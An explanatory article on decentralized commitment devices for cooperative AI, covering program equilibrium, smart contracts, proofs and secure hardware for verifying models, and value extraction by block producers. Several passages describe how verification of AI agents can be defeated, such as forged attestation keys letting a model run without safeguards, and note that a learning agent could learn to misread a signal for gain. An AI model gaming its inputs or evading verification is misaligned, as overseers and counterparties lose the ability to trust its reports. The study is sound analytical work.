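# Decentralized commitment devices for cooperative AI

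## Why AI agents would need commitment devices, and what the 2023 paper argues

A commitment device enforces a player's announced choice and lets the other players know that it will be enforced. Contracts, deposits and courts do this for people. A decentralized commitment device does it without relying on a single trusted operator. The main working example is the smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) proposed that AI agents could use such contracts to cooperate. They also argued that designers of cooperative agents should worry about the ways people already exploit blockchains. The proposal rests on an old observation in game theory that players who understand each other perfectly can still fail to cooperate because nothing holds them to their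 promises.

### Why a promise fails

The standard illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the player who picks the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's payoff is 1 higher from defecting, whether the other player cooperates (3 instead of 2) or defects (1 instead of 0). So both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated. Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs in the table, and a player who believes the promise still does best by defecting.

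Enforcement can lead to cooperation if it is conditional and the other player knows about it. If one player binds itself to cooperate no matter what, the other can defect and get 3, leaving it with 0. If the first player instead binds itself to cooperate if the other does and defect otherwise, the second player gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. But if the second player does not know about the commitment, it relies on the original payoff table and defects, the first player is bound to defect too, and both get 1. Sun and colleagues therefore define commitment as "an enforcement whose knowledge can change incentives". A commitment is credible when others have good reason to believe that the player will keep it.

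Commitments like "I cooperate if you do" may not determine an outcome, because the players move simultaneously and neither has an action to respond to. If both commit to matching the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their commitments. If one commits to matching and the other to mismatching, no outcome fits.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, got around the problem by letting players submit computer programs instead of actions. A shared computer runs all the programs, and each one reads the text of the others before choosing its owner's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise.

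If both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets 2. If one player submits a different program, the texts differ and the other player's program defects. The player who switched then gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both less than 2, so neither player gains by switching alone. This stable outcome is called a program equilibrium, and it doesn't require repeated play, reputation or goodwill.

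This construction requires the programs to be identical, so two programs that behave alike but differ by a stray space will defect against each other. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, called it fragile and unlikely to arise in practice, and proposed a program that cooperates with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the opponent does against this program. Two such programs simulate each other until one simulated copy cooperates by chance, and then every copy above it cooperates too. The program also sometimes cooperates with defectors. If the probability is one in ten, a program that always defects earns 1.2 on average against it in the game above, still well short of 2. In another line of work, reviewed in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), programs cooperate when they can prove that the other will reciprocate. However, according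 to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Oesterheld's approach supports fewer outcomes than Tennenholtz's exact matching, even with two players.

Tennenholtz proved that programs that check for an exact text match can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least its floor. A player's floor is the most it could secure if all the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible, which is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program contains a punishment for each possible deviator and plays the relevant one when a player's text does not match.

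Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, extended the result. A "folk theorem" in game theory is a proof that a very wide range of outcomes can be stable. This one shows that for any two-player game with finitely many strategies and payoffs that both players know, there is a set of commitment devices under which every achievable pair of payoffs that meets both floors can be reached in an equilibrium of the game of choosing devices. The devices are voluntary, so either player can decline to commit and play the original game. Each device responds to the other player's device, not to the action it produces, which removes the circularity of "I match you". Kalai and colleagues illustrate this circularity with two shops that each advertise a price of $500 but promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so that no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements.

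Their theorem also covers outcomes that need a shared coin toss. In one of their games, two players can fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2; if only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other nothing; if both give way, neither gets anything. Fighting is always the better choice for each player, so without commitment they get 2 each. If they tossed a coin for the 10, each would get 5 on average. If they randomize independently, they can average at most 3⅛ each. Kalai and colleagues give the same limit for Tennenholtz's programs in a close variant of the game. The devices generate the coin toss from numbers the players submit. Each player picks a random number between 0 and 1, and the devices add the two and keep the part after the decimal point. As long as one player picks at random, the other cannot bias the result. The loser of the toss would rather fight, but the device has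 already committed that player to giving way.

The theorem shows that good outcomes can be stable, but bad ones remain stable too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection, which gives each player 1, is still an equilibrium, and so is a lopsided deal in which one player averages 2.5 and the other gets 1. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that having so many equilibria makes a good deal of coordination necessary, and suggest that players talk first and then sign the same contract. They also treat devices as mathematical objects, leaving open which ones could exist in practice and what happens when players can only partly observe them.

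Both results also assume that something runs the programs honestly. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, describe two ways this assumption can fail. A player may be unable to inspect the other's code fully, or the other player may change the code after the inspection. The first problem is worse for neural networks, whose weights are far harder to read than a one-line program.

### Commitment on the Cooperative AI agenda

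The theory entered AI research as part of a wider programme. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They named four capabilities it should study: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They treated commitment separately because players in the Prisoner's Dilemma already know everything relevant, so better understanding or communication cannot help them. Their everyday example is a driver who blocks the road while waiting for a parking space. The driver would let the cars behind pass if those drivers could commit to not taking the space.

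Dafoe and colleagues sort commitment devices by whether one agent can set them up alone and whether the commitment is conditional on what others do. Conditional commitments are more powerful but usually harder to build. A device may remove an option or only penalize it; in the game above, a fine of more than 1 would be enough to deter defection. The means of commitment they list are reputation, which an agent stakes as collateral; delegation to a trusted planner; contracts; and hardware. They mention smart contracts among the technologies that could support contractual commitments without a central authority. They also warn that cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones, and that a device that makes promises believable will also make threats believable.

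*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that many existing commitment devices depend on physical action or human social norms, as legal contracts do, and argues that software-based ones, including smart contracts, are the more promising option for now. Another option is to alter an agent's weights so that it must act as promised, but the user could still switch the agent off.

### Blockchains and smart contracts

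A blockchain is a public database that many computers maintain together. The details here come from Ethereum's documentation, *Technical intro to Ethereum*, because Sun and colleagues mostly have that network in mind. A transaction is a signed request to publish a program, run an existing one, or send ether, the network's currency. The network processes transactions in batches of dozens to hundreds, called blocks. Anyone can become a validator by depositing ether as a stake. The protocol picks a validator at random to propose the next block, and other validators check it. Validators that misbehave can lose their deposit. The block producer is whoever chooses and orders the transactions in a block.

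Each block contains a cryptographic reference to the one before, so changing an old entry would require changing every later block too, with the agreement of the whole network. Smart contracts inherit this permanence. Once a developer publishes a contract, it has its own address and balance, and no user controls it. According to *Introduction to smart contracts*, nobody can delete it by default or reverse what it has done.

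An important exception is that developers often want to fix bugs, so some keep the power to change a contract's rules. *Upgrading smart contracts* describes how they do this. They publish a permanent front contract that passes every request to a second contract, which contains the rules and which they can replace. Users of such a contract have to trust its developers again. Some developers build in a delay so that users who dislike a coming change have time to leave. An agent that relies on a contract as a commitment first has to check whether its developers can change the rules.

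With that caveat, the contract closely fits Tennenholtz's setting. Its code is public, so both players can read the same rules, and a network of validators replaces the shared computer. If agent A wants to commit to paying agent B under certain conditions, it can publish a contract containing those conditions, which B can check before acting.

### The argument of the 2023 paper

The machine learning conference NeurIPS lists *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* under its 2023 workshop "Multi-Agent Security: Security as Key to AI Safety". It is a position paper that reports no experiment and relies on other people's results and a small traffic game worked through on paper. Of its six authors, Xinyuan Sun was at Flashbots, a research organization that studies how people profit from the ordering of blockchain transactions, and Matt Stephenson was at Pantera Capital, a blockchain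 investment firm. Thomas Thiery, Davide Crapis and Barnabé Monnot worked at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum network's development, and Jonathan Passerat-Palmbach was at both Flashbots and Imperial College London. All six had a professional interest in blockchains, which may have influenced their recommendation of the technology, although much of the paper describes how blockchains go wrong.

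The 2023 paper begins by identifying an assumption found throughout cooperative AI research, often unstated, that agents can commit credibly. The assumption is plain in work on programs that read each other, but less visible in multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents by reward while they interact. One method there, learning with opponent-learning awareness, has each agent account for how its opponent will learn, which requires the opponent's internal parameters. The researcher supplies these in a laboratory, but if the agents belonged to rival companies, somebody would have to prove that the reported parameters were the real ones.

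The natural candidate for a commitment device is a central mediator, which collects the players' messages or commitments and then signals or acts on their behalf. Sun and colleagues doubt that it would stay honest. They expect companies to show their parameters to the mediator rather than to competitors, and an agent can then bribe the mediator to misreport. The bribe carries little risk, because no single agent can produce evidence of the cheating. Auctions have the same weakness. In a second-price auction the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so with bids of 10 and 6 the winner pays 6. An auctioneer who sees both bids can add a fake bid of 9 and collect 9. Sun and colleagues do not expect reputation to prevent such behaviour, and they cite the US antitrust litigation over Google's advertising auctions as a warning. Agents that distrust the mediator can instead guess what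 their opponents will do from past behaviour, but then they lose some of the gains that commitment was meant to bring.

Researchers also study how agents can learn to coordinate without commitment devices when they must work with partners they have never met. Sun and colleagues argue that agents trained together tend to settle on arbitrary conventions, which break down when a stranger or a human joins. They suggest that commitment devices could help verify what an agent has learned.

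Blockchains let agents make commitments without relying on a single trusted operator. But the block producer still acts as a mediator, because it sees other people's pending commitments and decides their order. The profit available to whoever can insert, leave out or reorder transactions is called maximal extractable value (MEV), and the authors put the incentives at stake on these systems at several million to billions of dollars. They consider the record of MEV the most useful thing blockchains have to offer AI research, because it documents what happens to commitments when automated agents with real money try to get around them. Models that simply assume commitment leave this out.

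That inference is based on an analogy. The programs that exploit blockchains are mostly trading bots, and the paper has no evidence on whether agents that learn, or agents built on language models, would behave the same way. Its closing "Call for Action" is in effect a request for that evidence. The authors want researchers to show how well AI agents coordinate across a broad range of games when they can use decentralized commitments, and to measure how much worse the agents do because of the limits of real devices. They also want existing cooperative AI methods run on top of such devices, where opponents have a financial reason to look for weaknesses. They say earlier work had already shown that decentralized devices reduce the problems of central mediators, but concede that a significant gap remained in applying them to cooperative AI.

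## How a smart contract binds an agent, and what it cannot check

### The Stop Light Game

Two cars meet at an intersection, and each can go Fast, proceed with Caution or Stop. Sun and colleagues use this game, adapted from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, to show how a model of cooperation can contain an unstated assumption of commitment. The row player's payoff again comes first.

| | Other stops | Other is cautious | Other goes fast |
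|---|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 4, 4 | 2, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Caution** | 6, 2 | 2.1, 2.1 | 1, 3 |
| **Fast** | 7, 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

A traffic light picks one of four signals at random and shows it to both cars. Each signal's first letter is the row player's instruction, and the second is the column player's. FS and SF each have probability 1/3, and CS and SC each have probability 1/6. If both cars obey, the row player gets 7 under FS, 2 under SF, 6 under CS and 2 under SC, for an average of 13/3, or about 4.33. The game is symmetric, so the column player averages the same.

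Suppose a player must decide in advance whether to follow the light or always make the same move, while the other player follows the light. Always playing Fast yields 4.0 on average, always playing Caution yields 3.68, and always playing Stop yields 3.0. Neither player would gain by ignoring the light, so the scheme is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

Once the signal CS appears, each player could gain by disobeying it alone. The row player gets 6 from Caution but would get 7 from Fast, since the other car is stopping. The column player gets 2 from stopping but would get 3 from going Fast against a cautious car. If both go Fast, both get 0. (The paper's text swaps Row and Column here and in its bribery example; these figures follow the table.)

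Coarse correlated equilibrium is popular in multi-agent reinforcement learning because common learning methods converge to it. These methods compare an agent's total earnings with what it would have earned by playing one fixed move throughout, and obeying the light does best in this comparison. A method that also checks each signal separately would find that the agent could have earned more by playing Fast whenever the signal was CS. So in the standard model, agents obey the light only because their learning rule doesn't check for this profitable move, and their owners have a reason to choose a different rule.

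A smart contract can supply the missing commitment. Suppose each player deposits 1.5, and the contract destroys the deposit of anyone who disobeys. Under CS, the row player then gets 5.5 by going Fast and 6 by obeying, while the column player gets 1.5 by going Fast and 2 by obeying. Any deposit above 1 works, because no player can gain more than 1 by disobeying any of the four signals. Players who obey get their deposits back, so they lose only the use of the money while it is deposited.

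The deposit does not protect the players against a rigged light. If the row player bribes the operator to show FS, it can obey the signal, keep its deposit and collect 7 instead of its usual average of 4.33. It would pay up to 2.67 per draw for this, while the other player's payoff drops to 2. A single FS is not evidence of cheating, since a fair light shows it a third of the time. A fair light would show ten in a row only about once in 59,000 sets of ten draws, so an operator that cheated on every draw would soon be detected, but one that cheated occasionally could continue for a long time. The joint coin toss that Kalai and colleagues built into their devices would make the operator unnecessary, as long as neither player could see the other's number before choosing its own.

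The cars could also inspect each other's programs, as in Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, and obey the light only if the programs match. But suppose the row player's camera mistakes CS for FS. The two programs are identical and both run as written, yet the row player goes Fast and gets 7 instead of 6. Because the mistake raises the row player's payoff, the car's owner has a reason to tamper with the camera, and a learning agent could learn to misread the signal on its own. The deposit contract has the same weakness because it can read only what is on the blockchain. Somebody has to report which signal the light showed and what each car did. If the report is false, the contract will destroy an honest player's deposit.

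### Contracts that look for a consistent outcome

False reports matter less when the action is a payment, because the contract already holds the money. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) builds its theory around such cases. Each player submits a reaction function, a rule that gives its own action for every combination of the others' actions. Each player also deposits enough to cover its largest possible investment. A coordinating contract then searches for a fixed point, a set of actions in which every player follows its own rule. The contract makes those investments and returns the unused money.

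With two players and two actions, each player has only four possible rules: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player, or do the opposite. These rules depend on actions rather than program text, so a stray space in the code doesn't affect them. But matching is still circular, because if both players use that rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both fixed points.

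Gudmundsson and Hougaard deal with this by assuming that each player judges a pair of rules by the fixed point that player likes best. Two matching rules are then worth 2 to each player. A player who switches to always defecting makes mutual defection the only fixed point and gets 1, so cooperation is stable. They show that the matching pair is the only pair of rules that supports cooperation.

That conclusion depends on the players' optimism. If they expect the worse fixed point instead, a player who matches another matcher expects only 1. Always cooperating with a matcher is better, because it rules out mutual defection and yields 2. But the best response to a player who always cooperates is to defect and get 3, which leaves the cooperator with 0 and a reason to defect too. If both players are pessimistic, the only stable pair of rules among the sixteen possible is for both to always defect.

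The contract's code can settle which fixed point is chosen. Gudmundsson and Hougaard mention that players could agree on a selection rule beforehand. For matching rules, for example, a contract could start from some outcome and apply the players' rules repeatedly until nothing changes. It would stay at mutual cooperation or mutual defection, whichever it started from, and players can read the code to see which they will get. The choice is harder when the players want to coordinate but disagree about which fixed point is best. Gudmundsson and Hougaard exclude such pairs of rules from their definition of equilibrium. In practice somebody would have to write a selection rule, and that person would have much the same power as the operator of the traffic light.

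For larger groups paying for a shared benefit, one recommended rule is to match the average of the others' investments, rounded down. Suppose four players can each invest up to 10 and one of them refuses to invest anything. The other three cannot stay at 10, because each sees an average of 20/3, which rounds down to 6. Applying the rule again gives 4, then 2, 1 and 0, which leaves the free rider nothing to exploit. The rule is sensible, but players would not arrive at it from the theory alone, because with four or more players, some set of reaction functions can make any outcome stable, including terrible ones.

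### Proving what an agent runs

Many methods in cooperative AI need assurance about what is happening inside another agent, which no contract can hold in escrow. Learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), for example, works only if the opponent's reported parameters are real. Sun and colleagues describe two ways to establish that an agent runs what its owner reports. The owner can supply a cryptographic proof, or others can monitor the agent and penalize cheating. Secure hardware is another option.

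With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner first publishes a short fingerprint of the model's weights, which commits the owner to those weights without revealing them. The owner then writes the model's computation as a long list of equations and proves that the fingerprinted weights satisfy all of them. The verifier tests the proof with random challenges rather than checking every equation. Either the verifier or the proof system generates these challenges, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing them all. Checking typically takes seconds or less, but producing the proof takes a lot of computation.

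Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, needed 163 to 2,458 seconds to prove the classification of one image by MobileNet, a small image classifier. MobileNet normally takes well under a second, so the overhead was more than a hundredfold even in the fastest case. Sun and colleagues cite this paper for their claim that existing methods could handle networks the size of MobileNet or the language model GPT-2 at 10 to 20 times the normal running time, but it does not support that figure. Kang and colleagues did not test GPT-2 or give a comparison with ordinary inference.

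Proofs for large models are still slow to generate in most published tests. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured a slowdown of 249 to 341 times for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. The smallest slowdown they found in the literature was 24 times, for DeepProve, which its developers tested on models with under 300 million parameters. For a full pass through Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a proving time of 388 seconds, while Xia and colleagues' measurements imply about 25 minutes.

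The time these proofs take is changing quickly, though. *DiFR* (2025) cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, assuming a separate proof for every token. Newer systems prove the whole answer at once. Xia and colleagues also list a vendor's figure of 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on a single Nvidia H100, using a system called Attestable. At that speed, time would no longer be the main obstacle to proving what a model said.

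LOLA needs more than that, because it depends on how the opponent will learn. Xia and colleagues found that proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself. Instead of proving each step, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) audits the finished model on test inputs that the auditor picks. This takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. Such an audit can show that the model performs as claimed, but not how its owner will update it next.

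A valid proof may establish less than it seems to. Xia and colleagues point out that a provider can choose a large model's weights so that it computes no more than a much smaller model would, and the proof will still pass. An agent that relies on a proof has to check that the proven statement covers what it needs to know.

### Penalties and secure hardware

Monitoring is much cheaper, because the owner has to prove only the answers that somebody disputes. In a scheme by Kang and colleagues, the owner and the customer both put money in escrow. The owner sends its predictions without proofs, and the customer can contest any of them. If the owner cannot prove a contested prediction, it loses its deposit to the customer. If it can, the customer pays it twice the cost of the proof, which discourages frivolous challenges. The same paper includes a related protocol for proving a model's accuracy.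 *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes attacks that use forged data against other certification schemes, and found that this protocol was not vulnerable to them.

Customers can also check a random sample of predictions. Kang and colleagues calculate that 366 proofs, costing about $61 in total, are enough to establish with 95% confidence that a provider tampered with at most 1% of its predictions. The number of proofs needed does not depend on the number of predictions. Predictions for a million images would have cost $1,500 at Google's prices at the time, so the checks would have added about 4%.

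Random checks require larger deposits. In the Stop Light Game, a deposit just above 1 is enough only if the contract detects every violation. If it detects one in twenty, the deposit has to exceed 20. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties work poorly when an agent occasionally has a chance at an enormous gain, because that gain can exceed any deposit the agent would reasonably make. They cite a case on Ethereum where exploiting such an asymmetry caused a $20 million loss.

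A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps data secret and can prove which program it is running. The chip signs a report with a secret key, and outsiders check the signature. An owner could load its agent into one and let rivals confirm the fingerprint of the weights without seeing them. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which Nvidia's Hopper processors lost no more than 7% of their speed when running this way. However, everyone has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the chip.

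That security has proved fragile. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called *TEE.fail*, which uses a device placed between a computer's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the parts cost under $1,000 and that the attack extracted secret signing keys even from some fully updated machines. An attacker with such keys can also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI processors and run a model with no safeguards while its reports still look genuine. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

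The attack requires physical access to the machine, according to SecurityWeek. That requirement helps a company worried about remote hackers, but it helps an agent dealing with a rival much less, because the rival's owner may control the machine and has the strongest reason to cheat. Not all attacks need physical access, either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method for extracting the secret behind the signing keys of the first AMD processors to use the company's current protection scheme. Secure hardware therefore gives better assurance when the agents are hosted by a third party that both sides trust, but this brings back part of the dependence on an operator that decentralized devices were meant to remove.

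### Committing to forget

Secure hardware also allows an agent to commit to forgetting data. Proofs cannot provide this commitment, because they can show that an agent performed a calculation but not that the agent kept no copy of the data. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun study what agents could achieve with such a commitment, which they represent as an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories.

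The main example is the sale of information. A buyer wants to inspect the information before paying, but after inspecting it, the buyer has it and no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, which can destroy a market. If buyers cannot inspect the information, they offer only an average price, so the sellers of the best information leave and the average quality falls.

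Schlegel and Sun propose that the buyer pay into escrow before seeing the information. If the buyer likes it, the seller gets the money. If not, the buyer forgets what it saw and gets a refund. A human buyer cannot forget on demand, but an AI buyer could send a copy of itself into a trusted execution environment to read the material and return only a decision. If the copy declined, the hardware would delete its memory. Schlegel and Sun add that the buyer could also require the seller to forget the information after a sale, so that the seller could not resell it.

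Forgetting can even help the agent that forgets. In another of their examples, a shop sells to the same customer on two days, and the customer values the product at an amount between 0 and 1, all equally likely. If the shop remembers the first day, it charges 0.3 and then doubles the price for a customer who bought. Customers expect this, so only those who value the product at 0.6 or more buy on the first day, and the shop earns 0.45 on average. A shop that forgets charges 0.5 both days and earns 0.5 on average, because customers have no reason to hide what they would pay.

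These results assume that the agent really forgets the information. An owner who can read the memory of its secure hardware could copy the information during the inspection and then take the refund. Trusted hardware can still be useful for low-value information, but selling a valuable secret this way exposes the seller to the attack that *TEE.fail* demonstrated.

### What Ethereum's agent standards enforce

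Ethereum's developers have begun to standardize how agents find and assess one another. According to Singh (2026), a group from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the main standard, ERC-8004, in August 2025. It defines three public registries: one for agents' identities, one for feedback from their clients, and one for the results of independent checks on their work. Those checks could use any of the methods above, including proofs, secure hardware, and validators who rerun a job with their own money at stake.

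The registries record claims but do not hold agents to them. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* does not cover payments, or rewards and penalties for validators. It also acknowledges that the protocol "cannot cryptographically guarantee that advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious". According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a separate protocol, x402, helps an agent pay, while the registries help others decide whether to trust it.

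Agent registries have not helped much so far. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from their launch in early 2026 until May 13. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file and at least one working service address. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. Depending on the network, between 59% and 91% of reviewers showed signs of being one of several identities used by the same party. The registry for independent checks, which is the closest to what a commitment device needs, had no confirmed deployment on any of the three main networks.

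An identity in the registry is also weak evidence of what is behind it. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a developer objected that an agent's signature does not cover the language model it uses, so an owner could replace the model and keep the agent's name and record. The owner can also transfer the identity to someone else. A companion standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8126*, adds five types of security verification and a risk score from 0 to 100, which may help agents choose whom to deal with. But an agent that wants to make a binding promise still needs a separate contract to hold its deposit and a reliable way to tell that contract whether the agent kept the promise.

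## How those who order transactions can exploit the device

### What the order is worth

Even when a contract's code is sound and its inputs are accurate, someone else chooses the order in which it processes requests. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "miner extractable value" for the profit that miners, who then produced Ethereum's blocks, could take directly from smart contracts. Validators have since replaced miners, and the term is now "maximal extractable value" (MEV), but the profit still comes from seeing pending transactions and choosing their order.

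The clearest case is an automated market maker, a contract that trades from its own reserves and changes its price after every trade. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 of token A and 1,000 of token B, charges no fees and keeps the product of the two amounts at 1,000,000. If a user sells 100 A, the pool has 1,100 A and must keep 909.1 B, so the user gets 90.9 B. But a trader who sees the pending sale can sell 50 A just before it and buy A back just after.

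| | A in pool | B in pool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Trader sells 50 A | 1,050 | 952.4 | Trader gets 47.6 B |
| User sells 100 A | 1,150 | 869.6 | User gets 82.8 B |
| Trader sells 47.6 B | 1,090.3 | 917.2 | Trader gets 59.7 A |

The user loses 8.1 B and the trader gains 9.7 A. This is called a sandwich, and it breaks none of the contract's rules.

Users can protect themselves by setting a minimum amount they will accept. With no minimum, a trader who sold 1,000 A first would leave the user 23.8 B and gain 75.6 A. With a minimum of 90 B, the trader can sell only about 5.3 A first and gains about 1.1 A. However, a tight minimum also makes the sale fail when the price moves without any manipulation, and a loose one shows the trader how much it can take.

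The trader need not be the block producer, but traders compete for position, which passes much of the profit to whoever controls the order. Daian and colleagues observed bots bidding up transaction fees to get an earlier place in the block. By 2019, bots had made at least $6 million from one simple type of trade, in which a single transaction buys and resells at a guaranteed profit. In one case, someone apparently mistyped an order and offered ten times the market rate for an obscure token.

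Daian and colleagues also warned that this profit could undermine commitments the blockchain had already recorded. If past transactions were valuable enough, miners could rewrite recent blocks to take money that contracts had already paid out. They calculated that the profits available in 2019 made this attack feasible on Ethereum. Validators' deposits have since changed the cost of such an attack, but enforcement still depends on honest block production paying better than cheating.

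Sun and colleagues see the block producer as a mediator that can simulate the other players as often as it likes before it acts. A pending transaction completely describes what its sender will do, so a trader can try thousands of sandwiches on a copy of the pool and submit only the best one. Simulation can help players cooperate when it is mutual, as it is between Oesterheld's programs, but here the user cannot simulate the trader. An AI agent that reveals its program to a mediator would be in the user's position. If the agent were negotiating a price, the mediator could test every possible offer on a copy of it and find the worst deal the agent would accept.

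### Auctions with a dishonest auctioneer

An auctioneer who adds a false bid to a second-price auction has the same advantage, because the auctioneer sees the real bids first. Auction theorists call this a safe deviation, which means that no bidder could detect it alone. They call an auction credible if no safe deviation raises the auctioneer's expected revenue.

Under Akbarpour and Li's trilemma (2020), an auction that maximizes the seller's revenue cannot be credible, take sealed bids in a single round and make honest bidding the best strategy all at once. A sealed first-price auction is credible because the winner pays its own bid, but bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid. According to *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (Chitra, Ferreira and Kulkarni, 2023), Akbarpour and Li showed that only an ascending auction is credible, optimal and rewards honest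 bidding. The auctioneer can still plant a false bidder, but it doesn't know when the last real bidder will stop, and if it pushes the price too high, it fails to sell the item. However, an ascending auction can take any number of rounds.

In *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020), Ferreira and Weinberg reduced the number of rounds to two. In the first round, each bidder submits a deposit and a cryptographic commitment, which hides the bid and prevents the bidder from changing it. In the second, the bidders reveal their bids and the second-price rule applies. Anyone who doesn't reveal a bid loses the deposit.

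Suppose the real bids are 10 and 6, and the auctioneer has planted false bids of 7, 9 and 12 without knowing the real ones. After the real bidders open theirs, the auctioneer opens the 7 and the 9 and collects 9. But it cannot open the 12 without winning its own auction, so it loses the deposit on that bid. The false bids raised the price by 3, so any deposit above 3 makes the scheme unprofitable in this case.

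The proof requires very high valuations to be rare, meaning that the tail of their distribution is no heavier than an exponential one. If they are more common, the auctioneer can profit by hiding bidders from one another. In the attack Chitra and colleagues describe, Alice and Bob can communicate only with the auctioneer, which never tells Bob that Alice exists. The auctioneer gets Alice to open her bid, then shows Bob a sealed false bid slightly above hers. Neither notices anything wrong, because Alice thinks Bob is her only rival and Bob thinks he faces only the false bidder.

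They solve this by having everyone post on a public blockchain, so that all bidders see the same messages and nobody can add a bid once the opening begins. This makes the two-round auction credible for many more distributions, including some with much heavier tails, but they prove that it fails for at least one extreme distribution. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) presents an auction that works for all distributions and doesn't need a public channel. Its expected number of rounds is constant, but there is no fixed limit.

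Chitra and colleagues assume that the auctioneer can add messages to the public channel but cannot delete or delay anyone else's, whereas a block producer can do both for at least one block. If the producer keeps out the message revealing an honest bidder's bid until the deadline passes, the bidder loses both the auction and the deposit. The auction therefore has to stay open across many blocks with different producers, and those producers must not collude.

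### When the operator takes the whole gain

In theory, an operator can do much better than a sandwich trader. In *MEV and Credible Commitment Devices*, Sun models two players, A and B, who face the Prisoner's Dilemma, and an operator, C, who runs the only commitment device. A coalition's value is the total its members can secure together.

| Coalition | Value |
|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 1 |
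| C alone | 0 |
| A and B | 2 |
| A and C, or B and C | 3 |
| A, B and C | 4 |

Without the device, A and B both defect and get a total of 2. With it, A, B and the party that orders transactions can together secure the 4 that mutual cooperation produces. If A commits first, it can collect 3 by binding itself to cooperate only if B cooperates and also pays A 1. B gets 1 whether it accepts or refuses, so it loses nothing by accepting.

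A division of the 4 is stable if no coalition could do better on its own. A and C must get at least 3 between them, which leaves at most 1 for B. B can get 1 alone, so it must receive exactly 1. By the same reasoning, A must also receive exactly 1. Cooperation raises the total from 2 to 4, and C, the operator, receives the entire increase of 2.

Sun explains this as an auction for the device. The player who uses it gets 3 instead of 1, so each player would pay up to 2 to be the one who does, and competition drives the price up to 2. The players are then no better off than if the device did not exist. The Shapley value, a common standard of fairness, gives each participant its average contribution over all the orders in which the three could join, which here is 4/3 each. But A and C could get 3 by leaving B out, which is more than their combined share of 8/3, so the fair division is unstable.

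The result assumes that the device will enforce a demand made by a single player and that there is only one operator. If the device enforced only agreements that both players had signed, A and C would be worth just 1 together, and a division of 2, 2 and 0 would be stable too. The operator might still take everything, but nothing would force that outcome. Ethereum also picks a new block producer every 12 seconds, so a player who can wait has some protection against a greedy producer.

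*Credible commitment devices, MEV, and coalition formation*, the forum post that accompanied the slides, concludes that MEV arises "as a necessity" from using such devices. In the slides, Sun defines MEV as the most that any coalition could extort by using the device against the others, and says it equals the entire gain from coordination if forming coalitions costs nothing. That amount is best read as an upper limit. The user in the sandwich example lost about 9% of the sale, and could have lost less by setting a minimum price.

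### Games that finish before the device settles

Sun argues more generally in *Intelligence Beyond Commitment Devices* that some games will be too fast for a blockchain, however fast it becomes. A blockchain needs time to collect commitments, process them and publish the result, and until then it binds nobody. Software agents can start and finish a game in that interval. Sun concludes that many of these games will end badly and affect slower games as well.

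Suppose one user wants to sell 100 A for B and another wants to sell 100 B for A. If they traded directly, each could get 100. If both use the pool from the earlier example, whoever goes first gets 90.9 and whoever goes second gets 109.0. To trade directly, the users would have to find each other and agree on a price before the next block, but the block producer can choose the order of their pool trades without any such coordination.

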